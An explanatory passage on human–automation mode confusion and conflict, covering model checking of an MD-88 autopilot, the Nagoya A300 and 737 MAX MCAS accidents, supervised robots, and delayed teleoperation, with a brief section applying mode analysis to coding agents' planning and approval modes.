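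He next tested a repair that Leveson and Palmer (1997) had suggested in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors* after examining a model of the autopilot by hand. Capture would stay armed throughout ALT CAP and disarm only when the aircraft entered altitude hold. Turning the wheel as the aircraft neared 5,000 feet would then no longer remove the limit.

The repair fixed the original problem but created another. If the pilot pressed ALT HLD partway through the climb, capture would now disarm, but the pilot would still believe it was armed. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals but had not reported this conflict. Rushby changed the design so that ALT HLD would suspend the capture without cancelling it. The next search found a third problem. A pilot who pressed the capture button a second time during ALT CAP would expect this to cancel the capture,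 but the aircraft would still level off.

Rushby said that the best answer to this was not obvious, and for simplicity he made the autopilot ignore the capture button during ALT CAP. The program then found no disagreement in any of the seven states it could reach. This result is weaker than it looks because Rushby had written the autopilot and the pilot's belief as one set of rules, so his change blocked the button in both. The check therefore assumes the pilot knows that the button does nothing in ALT CAP. A pilot who didn't know this could press it, believe the capture was off, and be surprised when the aircraft levelled off. Bredereke and Lankenau report that later researchers favoured tools that model the autopilot and the pilot's belief separately, and that Rushby came to agree.

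Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief about capture at any moment, which produced many errors, as expected. He then gave the repaired design a light that was on exactly when capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. None of the pilot's actions then led to a surprise. But the model pilot always looks and acts on what the light shows at that instant, whereas the real captain acted a moment after looking. Several cockpit studies have tracked pilots' eyes to find out whether they notice such lights at all.

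*Pilot autopilot interaction* examines whether displays give the user enough information to do the task reliably. If the autopilot responds differently to the same button in two states that look identical on the display, even a pilot who checks the display every time can make a mistake.

Rushby wrote that he had no idea whether his rules matched the MD-88's actual autopilot. His models had between 7 and 14 states. Model checkers routinely handled tens of millions of states in hardware design, so size alone would probably not have prevented larger studies. In 2002, he was still looking forward to trying the method on a more realistic example.

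### Whose mental model?

The method needs a description of what the pilot believes, which can't be observed directly. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, regard this as a strong limitation and argue for a different approach. Bredereke and Lankenau concede that mental models take a lot of effort to extract, that they change as people learn and forget, and that someone in the middle of a task uses only the part that seems relevant.

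Rushby replies that he is looking for bad designs, so he doesn't need to know what any particular pilot believes. He can use a generic mental model taken from a training manual or from a simple expectation, such as that pressing a button twice should undo the first press. In a passage that Bredereke and Lankenau quote, he makes the stronger claim that most reported surprises arise because the automation is so poorly designed that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately".

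A survey of airline pilots supports the first of these points better than the second. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe described an aircraft that was beginning to capture its assigned altitude when air traffic control ordered a lower one. The pilot dialled in the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing without levelling off. Of the 89 pilots asked to explain this, 49 per cent gave only acceptable explanations and 42 per cent gave no acceptable ones. Across all five of the survey's scenarios, neither flying experience nor the source of a pilot's automation training predicted who did well.

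So a mental model that lacks the details of altitude capture is realistic for many pilots, including experienced ones. But about half of the pilots who were asked did understand the situation, which suggests that pilots can form an accurate model of this behaviour. These pilots had time to think about a written question, though, and fewer might have predicted the aircraft's behaviour in the middle of a climb.

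Another option is to search a design for features known to cause trouble. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues list six: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, mode changes without a command from the operator, poor feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues applied the list to a partly invented flight management system based on a pilot's guide for the MD-11 airliner. In one case, the aircraft was descending too fast and levelled off automatically until it slowed down. The pilot saw a message that the aircraft had exceeded the speed limit, but the mode display did not change, so the pilot could not tell that the system had entered another mode.

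This kind of search can point a designer to a risky mode change before anyone has written down what pilots believe. It still needs some account of those beliefs, because whether a side effect is unintended, or feedback is poor, depends on what the user expects. Rodriguez and colleagues say they learned from the earlier work on the MD-88 that a specification of the software was not enough, and that they had to add a simple model of how its user sees it. The list and the model checker work well together, because a person can use the list to decide where to look and the checker to try combinations that the person would miss. For example, Rushby's final repair passed the model check, but a designer working from Leveson's list would have questioned it, because a button that the autopilot ignores limits the operator's authority.

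Pizziol and colleagues search for such features automatically. Their diagram of the possible states has one marker for the autopilot and one for the pilot's awareness. A mode change that the pilot sees moves both markers, while a hidden one moves only the autopilot's. Some later changes require both markers to be in the same place. If a hidden change has made this impossible, the analysis identifies a possible conflict. The method also assumes that the pilot knows the autopilot's logic and goes wrong only by missing a change, which might not have been true of the MD-88 captain.

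The researchers tested the method with ten general aviation pilots in a simulator whose autopilot contained three conflicts that the analysis had predicted. Eight pilots did not notice the first, which put them at risk of colliding with another aircraft. All ten noticed the second, but three handled it wrongly. All ten also noticed the third, but only one reported understanding what the autopilot was doing. As predicted, each conflict caused trouble for at least some of the pilots. Because the researchers built the flight around conflicts they had already found, the test could not show how many others the method misses.

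### Coding agents with planning, approval and automatic modes

Coding agents, which write and change software for a user, often have modes much like those of an autopilot. In a planning mode, the agent reads files and proposes a plan but is not supposed to change anything. In an approval mode, it asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In an automatic mode, it does these things without asking. The names and exact rules differ between products.

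Suppose an agent leaves its planning mode only when the user clicks a button to approve the plan. The user reads the plan and types "Good, but use the newer library". The agent revises the plan and waits for the click, but the user assumes the work has started and goes to lunch. An hour later, the user finds that no file has changed. The user has been wrong about the agent's mode since sending the reply, but this is the first sign they notice. By then they may suspect a crash, a slow job or a lost message, because any of these would also leave the files unchanged.

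The opposite error could occur if the approve button switched the agent straight to automatic mode when the user expected to confirm each deletion. Leveson's list includes this kind of unintended side effect. This error is more dangerous because the user may not discover it until a file is missing.

Rushby's method would suit both of these cases, because there are only a few modes and ordinary program code can enforce them. A developer could write down the transitions, add a simple model of what users expect the button to do, and search for disagreements between the two. The language model is unpredictable, but the developer can model it as loosely as Rushby modelled the aircraft's physics, by assuming it may request any action at any time. If the code still blocks every edit in planning mode, and every route to the files passes through that code, then no output from the model can get around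 the block. This check can show that a forbidden action never happens, but not that the agent will carry out the plan correctly once it has permission.

Free-text instructions are much harder to model. A user might write, "Don't touch the tests until I've looked at them." This works like a mode, since it changes what the agent should do with later commands, but no button or label corresponds to it. A model checker could handle the $2^{20}$ combinations (just over a million) of 20 such instructions, each in force or not, but the rules for when each one applies are hard to write. Rushby could state exactly when the autopilot disarmed its capture, but nobody can write an equally exact rule for when a language model will stop following a sentence, because this depends on the wording, on everything else in its working record, and partly on chance. The record also changes as the agent reads files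 and receives results, and context compaction can remove the sentence altogether.

Bredereke and Lankenau's definition also requires general agreement about what counts as an event. They consider this unproblematic in a cockpit, where pilots and designers agree that pressing a button is an event. In a conversation with an agent, there may be no such agreement. The user and the agent may differ on whether "Good, but use the newer library" is a conditional approval or a request for another draft.

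Free-text instructions also limit what training can do. Mauro and colleagues recommend teaching pilots what each mode controls, what data it uses, what targets it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or misses them. A developer could explain this for a planning mode on a single page, but not in advance for an instruction such as "be careful with the database". The user who gives that instruction may not have decided exactly what it should mean either.

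For agents, then, it makes sense to move the most important restrictions from the conversation into modes that code enforces and the screen displays. "Don't touch the tests" could become a lock on the test folder. The user could see whether the lock was on, and a developer could check every way of turning it off. Instructions about how to do the work, such as which library to use, would mostly have to stay in the conversation.

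## Nagoya and the 737 MAX: pilots and automation working against each other

After the MD-88's captain accidentally cancelled the levelling-off, the autopilot followed his last setting and kept climbing. Automation can also keep moving a control surface one way while the pilot pushes the other way. This kind of conflict preceded the crashes of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994 and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in October 2018 and March 2019.

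### When two sensible actions collide

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?*, describe the pilot and the autopilot as two agents that can both change what the aircraft does. Suppose one agent's action tends to bring the aircraft to state $S_a$ and the other's tends to bring it to state $S_b$. The two actions are in conflict if

$$S_a \neq S_b$$

and the difference matters for safety or for the purpose of the flight. Neither agent needs to have made a mistake, because each action can fit that agent's own plan.

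Their examples mostly concern two agents that both control altitude. If the aircraft is at 4,000 feet and one agent is trying to climb to 6,000 while the other is trying to descend to 2,000, their goals contradict each other, and someone has to decide which one prevails. But agents with the same goal can also conflict. If both are aiming for 5,000 feet, but one takes the current altitude to be 6,000 and the other takes it to be 4,000, one will try to descend and the other will try to climb. Correct information would end this conflict without either agent changing its goal. Agents can also compete for a limited resource, as when a climb and a turn together need more thrust than the engines have.

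When an aircraft resists a pilot's commands, the pilot may not be able to tell whether the automation has a conflicting goal or wrong information. At Nagoya, the pilots were trying to land while the autopilot was commanding a climb. On the 737 MAX, software pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated a danger that did not exist.

### Two control surfaces on one tail

An airliner's tail has a small horizontal wing called the stabiliser, with a hinged flap called the elevator along its rear edge. When the pilot pushes the control column forward, the elevator swings down, the tail rises and the nose drops. Holding the column in one position for a whole flight would be exhausting, so the stabiliser can tilt to keep the aircraft in balance. Either the pilot or the automation can make this adjustment, which is called trimming. Normally the pilot makes a quick correction with the elevator,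 and the stabiliser then tilts to move the nose in the same direction until the pilot no longer has to push or pull the column.

The trouble starts when the two surfaces move in opposite directions. If the stabiliser tilts by $\Delta\delta_s$ degrees in the nose-up direction and the elevator moves by $\Delta\delta_e$ degrees in the nose-down direction, the turning effect on the aircraft changes by roughly

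$$\Delta M \approx k_s\,\Delta\delta_s - k_e\,\Delta\delta_e$$

where a positive result raises the nose. On the A300, the stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so $k_s$ is considerably larger than $k_e$. The elevator moves faster, however. A pilot who pushes against a moving stabiliser may therefore succeed for several seconds before the larger surface overcomes the push. Once the elevator reaches its stop, pushing harder does nothing, and the pilot has to move the stabiliser back or reduce thrust.

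### China Airlines flight 140

The flight from Taipei was approaching Nagoya on the night of 26 April 1994, with 271 people on board and the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the go lever, which starts a go-around, where the aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) from Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever, and a pilot operates it by moving the fingers as if to grip that knob.

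The engines sped up, and the aircraft levelled off above its proper path to the runway. The captain told the first officer that he had triggered the lever and ordered him to "disengage it". Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of them switched on both autopilots. The investigators could not establish which pilot did this or whether the other knew, but they thought the crew may have wanted help getting back to the path. The go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots began a climb while the first officer was already pushing the column forward to descend.

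| Seconds after the lever | What happened | Stabiliser, nose-up | Elevator, nose-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | A pilot switches on the autopilots | 5.3° | 3.5° |
| About 31 | The stabiliser nears its limit as the first officer pushes | 12.3° | 8.5° |
| 52 | A protection system increases thrust | 12.3° | 9.9° |
| 58 | The captain takes over and pushes fully forward | 12.3° | Close to its limit |

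The first officer's push worked for a while. He also reduced thrust, and the aircraft descended towards its proper path, but he had to push harder and harder. He pressed the trim switch on the control wheel three times, probably to relieve the force, although the switch had no effect while an autopilot was on.

He turned the autopilots off 44 seconds after the slip. This ended the conflict, but the stabiliser stayed where they had left it. Two seconds later he said, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." The aircraft was slowing, and its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was increasing. If this angle becomes too steep, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. A system designed to prevent stalls increased the thrust automatically, but with the stabiliser so far out of position, the extra thrust also forced the nose up.

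The captain took over and still seems to have wanted to land. He reduced the thrust, found that he could not hold the nose down, and said, "What's the matter with this?" He then gave up the landing and applied full thrust, which raised the nose to more than 52 degrees. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer had triggered the lever, killing all but seven of the people on board.

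### A correct display and the wrong conclusion

The mode display showed GO AROUND, and the captain pointed this out twice while the first officer was pushing. Unlike the MD-88 captain, he had not mistaken the mode, but he could not get the aircraft out of it. The pilots apparently pressed the button for the landing mode, which had no effect on its own. They first had to select a different mode for vertical control and another for direction. The manual did not make this clear. If a pilot selected only the vertical mode, GO AROUND disappeared from the display even though part of the function stayed active.

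The pilots also seem not to have known what pushing on the column would do in go-around mode. In most modes, a force of more than about 15 kilograms on the column disconnected the autopilot. While the autopilot was lining the aircraft up with the descent path, a push adjusted the flight path, and the autopilot resumed control when the pilot let go. In go-around mode, the same push moved the elevator, but the autopilot stayed on and trimmed against it. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought that experience with the other modes, or the captain's time on the Boeing 747, could have led the crew to believe they could safely overpower the autopilot.

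The manual contained a caution about this danger. It also said that pilots could override the autopilot to protect themselves if it misbehaved, but it did not explain how to recognise when that was happening. A pilot who thought the autopilot was faulty could have read this as permission to push against it.

The crew had no clear sign that the stabiliser was moving. Two indicators on the central pedestal showed its position, and two striped wheels there turned with it, but they were not always in the pilots' view and the cockpit was dark. The aircraft could make a sound, known as the whooler, when the stabiliser moved continuously. In the original design, it also sounded while an autopilot was on. The British authorities had asked Airbus to reduce excessive use of the sound during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it from all automatic flight.

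The two pilots also had different evidence. The first officer could feel the column resisting, while the captain, whose hands may not have been on it, was reading the mode display. As the captain gave one instruction after another, the first officer did not mention how hard he had to push. If they had combined their evidence, they might have suspected the autopilot earlier.

### Three incidents and an optional repair

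Crews had met this kind of conflict in 1985, in 1989 at Helsinki and in 1991 at Moscow. The triggers differed, but each time the conflict left the stabiliser badly out of position. The NTSB (1994) described the Moscow case in a letter sent four months after the Nagoya crash. An Airbus A310 pitched up three times and nearly stalled at the top of each climb. The autopilot disconnected during the first climb, but the crew didn't know where it had left the stabiliser and regained control only after the third.

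After the 1985 incident, Airbus made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed or pulled hard on the controls, except in go-around mode and the last part of an automatic landing. In June 1993 it offered a modification that extended this to go-arounds above 400 feet. Airbus classified the modification as "recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it when the flight computers next needed repair. None went for repair in the ten months before the accident. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the aircraft's abnormal state.

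It also criticised the crew's coordination, their knowledge of the automation and the captain's delay in taking over. These criticisms are fair, since switching off the autopilots and trimming the nose down early would probably have saved the flight. But the earlier crews had got into much the same trouble, and Airbus had not explained those incidents fully enough for airlines to see what they had in common. China Airlines had used the Moscow case in training, but neither pilot had attended that training, because they were not yet flying the A300-600R.

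### Software that stopped and started again

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and this changed how it handled at high angles of attack. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose when the angle of attack became too high. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and on any one flight it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

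A single activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. If the pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS stopped. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released them, it started again. Suppose each of $n$ activations ran its full course, and the pilot restored $u_i$ degrees after each one. The stabiliser would then have moved in the nose-down direction by

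$$2.5n - \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \ \text{degrees}$$

The 2.5-degree limit applied to each movement of the stabiliser, and only the stabiliser's physical travel limited the total. A pilot who restored the full 2.5 degrees every time could continue indefinitely, but one who restored only 1.5 would lose a degree with each activation. After five activations, the stabiliser would be as far out of position as after two full activations with no correction.

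After Nagoya, the NTSB listed protections in Boeing and Douglas aircraft that the A300 lacked. One was a switch that interrupted automatic trim when the pilot moved the column firmly against it. Earlier 737s had such a switch, but on the MAX, MCAS bypassed it when the pilot pulled back, because MCAS was meant to work when a pilot was pulling the nose too high. So when a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, the pilot's natural reaction of pulling back no longer stopped the trim.

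### Two Lion Air crews in the same aircraft

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew flew a 737 MAX from Bali to Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report of Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT, 2019), the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and continued throughout the flight. Other warnings showed that the captain's airspeed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's.

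The captain compared the instruments, decided that his own were wrong and gave the first officer control. He then noticed that the aircraft trimmed itself nose-down whenever the first officer stopped trimming. After this had happened three times and the column had become too heavy to hold comfortably, he used two switches to cut electric power to the stabiliser. He turned the power back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut it again. The crew trimmed by hand with the trim wheel for the rest of the flight.

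They had found an action that worked without finding the cause. The captain reported afterwards that the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabiliser automatically, had been running in the wrong direction. Turning the power off, on and off again had shown him that the electric trim was responsible, which was all he needed to know to keep control. A third pilot in the cockpit could watch and think without having to fly.

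In the maintenance log, the captain reported the disagreeing instruments and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the crew's use of the cutout switches. Engineers worked on the symptoms he had listed. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft without knowing how the previous crew had kept control.

The crew faced the same warnings. The first officer searched the handbook for the unreliable airspeed checklist while the captain flew and air traffic control kept calling. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain repeatedly trimmed the nose back up, which kept the aircraft under control for several minutes. He then handed over to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to undo each nose-down movement. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

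The runaway stabiliser checklist would have led the crew to the cutout switches, but it described trim that ran continuously. This trim stopped by itself or when the captain pressed his switches, and each correction seemed to work. The 737's trim wheels turn noisily beside the pilots' knees, so the movement was not hidden as it had been at Nagoya. But pilots were used to the wheels turning during normal flight, because the speed trim system moved them too.

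The KNKT attributed the accident to a combination of factors, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, the missing information about MCAS, the incomplete log entry and the way the crew handled the emergency. The first flight shows that a crew could recover without having heard of MCAS. It is weak evidence that crews in general could be expected to, because the first crew had an extra pilot and the captain of the second flight was flying by the faulty instruments.

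### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim and instructed them to use the cutout switches. According to the official Ethiopian investigation, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX used the switches on 10 March 2019, after the nose-down trim had activated a second time. By then the stabiliser was well out of balance.

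The engines were still at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying faster than its maximum operating speed. At such speeds, air pressure on the tail can make the manual trim wheel extremely hard to turn, and the first officer said the wheel was not working. The flight data show two brief nose-up commands from the electric trim switches shortly before the crash, which indicates that the crew had restored power to the stabiliser. MCAS then moved the stabiliser nose-down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

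The Ethiopian investigators named the repeated MCAS inputs as the probable cause. The American and French investigation agencies agreed that MCAS was central but objected that the final report gave too little attention to the crew's performance, including the uncontrolled speed. The pilots had identified the right system to turn off, but turning it off did not reverse the trim it had already applied, and the excess speed made that trim much harder to correct. The first officer at Nagoya had also been left with the automation's trim after disconnecting the autopilots.

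### The pilots whom Boeing had assumed

In September 2019, the NTSB published a safety recommendation report, ASR-19-01, on the assumptions behind the 737 MAX's safety assessment. Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it should not. Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the movement, counter it with the column and electric trim, and use the cutout switches if necessary. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

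The tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. A real fault also set off the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude warnings, so the test pilots had an easier problem to diagnose than the airline crews did. The NTSB found that the crews on the two accident flights and the preceding Lion Air flight did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely let the unwanted trim return several times before cutting it off.

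The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing consider the combined effect of all the alerts a fault could produce, and to apply the same principle to other aircraft. It also called for standards for diagnostic tools that would help pilots see which failure indications mattered most. These recommendations would address a weakness in testing one fault at a time, since pilots who can recognise a runaway stabiliser when nothing else is wrong may not recognise it while the column is shaking and the instruments disagree.

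### Robots that followed their own plans

Supervisors can misread a conflict even when they are on the ground and in no danger. In July 2011, a French research team was flying an unmanned helicopter that was supposed to visit three waypoints in order. On the way to the first, it began to rain, and a safety pilot took manual control. Pizziol and colleagues report that he happened to fly over the first waypoint while trying to land. The software registered the waypoint as reached and moved on to the next phase of its plan.

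When the rain stopped, the pilot handed control back. The team expected the helicopter to resume its flight to the first waypoint, but it set off for the second. They thought it was malfunctioning and began to panic. Nobody present, including the researchers testing the system, worked out the real reason. The software could not detect the position of the switch that gave the safety pilot control, and the normal notice that it had moved to a new phase never reached the operators' procedure.

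Dehais and colleagues deliberately created a similar surprise in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (2012). Their volunteers supervised a ground robot and tried to identify a target. Partway through, the robot's battery ran low and it began returning to base, as its safety rules required. Most volunteers did not understand why it was leaving and kept trying to identify the target. The robot's display showed the reason, but they were concentrating on the target.

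In related work published in 2011, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay tried interrupting that concentration. They briefly replaced the information the operator was looking at with an explanation of the conflict, which helped operators accept the robot's return. Outside the laboratory, the operator might need the information that the method removes. The method also depends on the system correctly detecting the conflict. This is easy for a low battery, but MCAS could not have reported that its own sensor was wrong.

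### Yielding to the pilot

The most direct remedy is for the automation to disconnect when a person pushes hard against it. The NTSB recommended this for the A300 and A310 at every altitude and in every mode. Airbus's 1993 modification still left the autopilot engaged below 400 feet, because Airbus expected pilots to need only slight corrections there. The NTSB was not satisfied, because the stabiliser could still reach its limit before landing.

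Disconnecting the automation also creates risks. The pilot may push on the controls by accident or for a bad reason, and automation that always yields cannot prevent the resulting mistake. The pilot also has to notice that the automation has disconnected. In the simulator study by Pizziol and colleagues, the autopilot disconnected during a brief overspeed, and another alarm suppressed the usual disconnection sound. The pilots took between 3 and 37 seconds to make their first relevant response, although they only had to press the autopilot button. They were watching the altimeter closely, so a distracted crew might have taken longer.

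Finally, an autopilot that yields stops opposing the pilot but leaves the stabiliser where it is. The Moscow crew went through two more steep climbs after their autopilot had disconnected. Disconnecting early in the conflict avoids most of this problem, so the threshold has to be low enough that the autopilot disconnects before the stabiliser has moved far, but not so low that an ordinary nudge disconnects it.

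### Announcing the opposition

A signal could instead alert the pilot that the automation is trimming the other way. Both could still act, and the pilot would decide which is right. The NTSB thought that an alert for stabiliser movement would probably have prevented the Nagoya accident.

Announcing trim movement places another demand on the pilot's attention. Airbus removed the whooler from automatic flight after complaints that it sounded too much, and on the 737 MAX several warnings already competed with the sight and sound of the trim wheel. If an announcement reports only the movement, the pilot still has to work out the cause. Pizziol and colleagues suggest giving the reason as well, for example that the aircraft has levelled off because it is flying too fast and the chosen vertical speed is inconsistent with its target.

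Their simulator results suggest why such a message might be needed. Most of the pilots missed the first conflict, even though they had studied the autopilot's logic, recalled it at least twice and practised all three of the test's conflicts beforehand. The study did not test the proposed message, so its results don't show how much an explanation would have helped. The researchers were more cautious in their earlier analysis, where they wrote that informing a person has an uncertain effect because people can miss or misunderstand a display.

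### Limiting the automation's authority

A third approach is to restrict what the automation can do without the pilot. Pizziol and colleagues describe the strictest version, in which neither agent may make a change that the other does not share. This prevents hidden changes, but it isn't always practical. A system that has to respond within a second or two cannot wait for a person to agree, and they point out in later work that an autopilot has to disconnect when the aircraft leaves the conditions in which the autopilot can control it.

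A milder version lets the automation act but limits its total effect to what the pilot can overcome. Boeing did this when it revised MCAS, and the FAA approved the changes in November 2020. The software now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract with the column alone. The sum in the earlier formula therefore no longer keeps growing, and the pilot does not have to keep offsetting it.

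The drawback is that the automation will sometimes do less than the situation requires. If a pilot needed a second nose-down correction during the same event, MCAS would not supply it. And when the two sensors disagree by more than 5.5 degrees, the software switches itself off for the rest of the flight, so the pilots lose the help Boeing added it to provide.

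## Remote manipulation with delay: telling a slow response from a failed command

At Nagoya, the first officer could feel the control column resist as he pushed it, but someone on Earth operating a robot arm on the Moon would get no such immediate sign. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, put the signal's round trip, relayed by satellite, at five to six seconds. During that time, the operator cannot tell whether the response is delayed or the command has been lost.

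### Move and wait

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began measuring the problem in the early 1960s. *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) reported an experiment on how delay lengthens a simple task. The operator had to guide a remote hand to a small block and grasp it. The hand could slide in two directions and close its grip. The delays were 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds.

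Ferrell (1965) reported in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* that most operators, without instruction, adopted the same strategy for coping with the delay. They made a move, stopped until they could see its result, and then made the next one. Ferrell called this "move-and-wait". Operators did this so consistently that he could use measurements made without a delay to predict how long a task would take with one.

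Ferrell's device was rudimentary, so Black repeated the test with an arm that copied the movements of the operator's own arm and hand. He delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running one videotape through two recorders, the first to record the scene and the second to play it back. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and placed a plate with a hole over a peg. They did these tasks 360 times in all, half of them with the delay.

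All three adopted move-and-wait, although Black had not taught it to them and they did not know the earlier studies. Their first moves were too large in every direction, but they improved with practice. Even then, the tasks took about ten times as long with the delay as without it.

Most of the extra time came from the waits, each of which cost slightly more than the delay itself. If a task takes $T_0$ seconds without a delay and requires $N$ waits, then roughly

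$$T \approx T_0 + N\,(t_d + t_r)$$

where $t_d$ is the delay and $t_r$ is the time the operator takes to react once the result appears. Suppose a task takes 5 seconds without a delay and needs 12 waits, the delay is 3.5 seconds and the reaction time is 0.2 seconds. The waits add $12 \times 3.7 = 44.4$ seconds, for a total of about 49. The inputs are invented, but the result is close to Black's tenfold increase. Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya (2020), in *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation*, give a longer formula that counts the final grasp separately. It also rises in a straight line with the delay.

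More precise tasks require more waits. Ferrell found that the number of waits grew in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio of the distance to move to the permitted error. Cutting the clearance around a peg from half an inch to an eighth therefore adds the same number of waits whether the move is long or short. In Black's plate task, the final positioning took significantly longer with the smaller hole when there was a delay, but the size of the hole made no clear difference without one.

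These times cover only successful attempts. When a student made a serious error, such as knocking the objects out of place, Black stopped the trial and repeated it later, so the times don't reflect any accidents the delay caused.

### Why continuous correction overshoots

Suppose the arm is 10 centimetres short of a peg, and the operator moves it at 5 centimetres per second until the picture shows it in place. With a three-second delay, the arm reaches the peg after two seconds, but the operator does not see this for another three seconds. By then the arm is 15 centimetres past the peg. If the operator reverses at the same speed and again stops when the picture looks right, the arm ends up 15 centimetres short of the peg.

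Slowing down helps. If the operator continuously corrects in proportion to the error visible in the picture, the actual error $x$ changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-d)$$

where $d$ is the delay and $k$ is the strength of the correction, as a fraction of the visible error per second. If $kd$ is below about 0.37, the arm settles on the target without swinging past it. Between 0.37 and 1.57 it swings back and forth by less each time, and above 1.57 the swings grow. With Black's delay of 3.5 seconds, the operator would have to correct at no more than about a tenth of the visible error per second to avoid overshoot. At about 45 per cent per second, the arm would never settle.

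*Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* similarly treats the problem as a limit on how fast a person can correct through a delayed loop, and tests the analysis with a person tracking a target in real time. Farajiparvar and colleagues report a consistent result from robotic surgery, where performance under delay improved when the instrument moved less for a given movement of the surgeon's hand. This scaling reduces $k$ even if the surgeon does nothing differently.

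Move-and-wait is slower, but it avoids overshoot because the picture shows where the arm is once the arm has stood still for a full delay. It works only if the task allows pauses. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study for remote surgery, participants following a path began to move and pause when the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds, which preserved their accuracy but took longer. When the researchers imposed a pace, accuracy fell substantially at these delays, and some participants could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed.

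Much shorter delays can also change how people work. In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, many participants used move-and-wait at delays of only 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. From measurements of brain activity, the researchers estimated that operators recognise that right-hand control has become worse at a delay of 0.15 seconds. But Farajiparvar and colleagues summarise a study of remote heart procedures that found no significant difference between delays of 0.1 to 0.25 seconds and no delay, and an effect on the surgeon's performance only above 0.4 seconds. The tasks and measures differ too much to give a single threshold. People may also notice a delay, and start to compensate for it, before their results get worse.

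Early work on perception suggests that a delay can also change how people interpret a machine's movements. According to *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments*, Richard Held and colleagues found that people could hardly adapt to a delay of even 0.3 seconds and no longer experienced the remote device's movements as their own. An operator in that position has to work out which command caused which movement, much as a supervisor does.

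### The arm that did not move

Black's students sometimes gave commands that failed, and the delay made these failures harder to recognise. The students could not feel what the arm touched. If a student lowered the control too far, the motors pressed the jaws against the table so hard that the arm could only move upwards, and the next sideways command had no effect. Students sometimes went through several cycles of moving and waiting before correcting this, particularly when they were worried about losing an otherwise good position.

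In principle, one cycle should have been enough to recognize a failed command, because the delay was always 3.5 seconds and a slow response could not explain a picture that had not changed after four. But students near the target were making very small moves and watching the arm on a television picture with poor depth, so a blocked move may have looked like one that was too small. The two call for different corrections, since a small move needs another push in the same direction and a jammed arm needs lifting.

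Without the delay, the students learned to judge depth by moving the arm rapidly back and forth around the target, which was impossible when each movement took 3.5 seconds to appear. The arm might also shift without an intended command while they waited, because their hands drifted and breathing alone could move the control enough to matter during a precise alignment.

Black recommended a brake to hold the arm still while the operator waited, and a simple visual display of the force on the jaws. He preferred a visual display to sending the force back to the operator's hand, which Ferrell had shown could make a delayed system unstable. With a force display, a student would have seen immediately after the delay that the arm was pressing on something, which the picture could not show.

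### Drawing the expected arm over the real one

A computer can also help by calculating the arm's response to each command and drawing it over the delayed video, so the operator sees what the arm should do before the picture arrives. In *Predictive Display For Teleoperation With Delay*, NASA describes a system in which a phantom robot responds immediately to the operator's controls and the image of the real robot follows. The operator can line up the phantom with the target in one continuous movement, without waiting after each correction.

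The phantom shows the expected result and the video shows the confirmed one. Sheridan (1984) explains that the two coincide if the operator stops moving for at least one round-trip delay. He reported that, with delays of one to three seconds, such displays reliably reduced completion times by "50-150 percent". No reduction can exceed 100 percent, so the figures may give the extra time needed without the display as a percentage of the time needed with it. If so, the display reduced completion times by about 33 to 60 percent.

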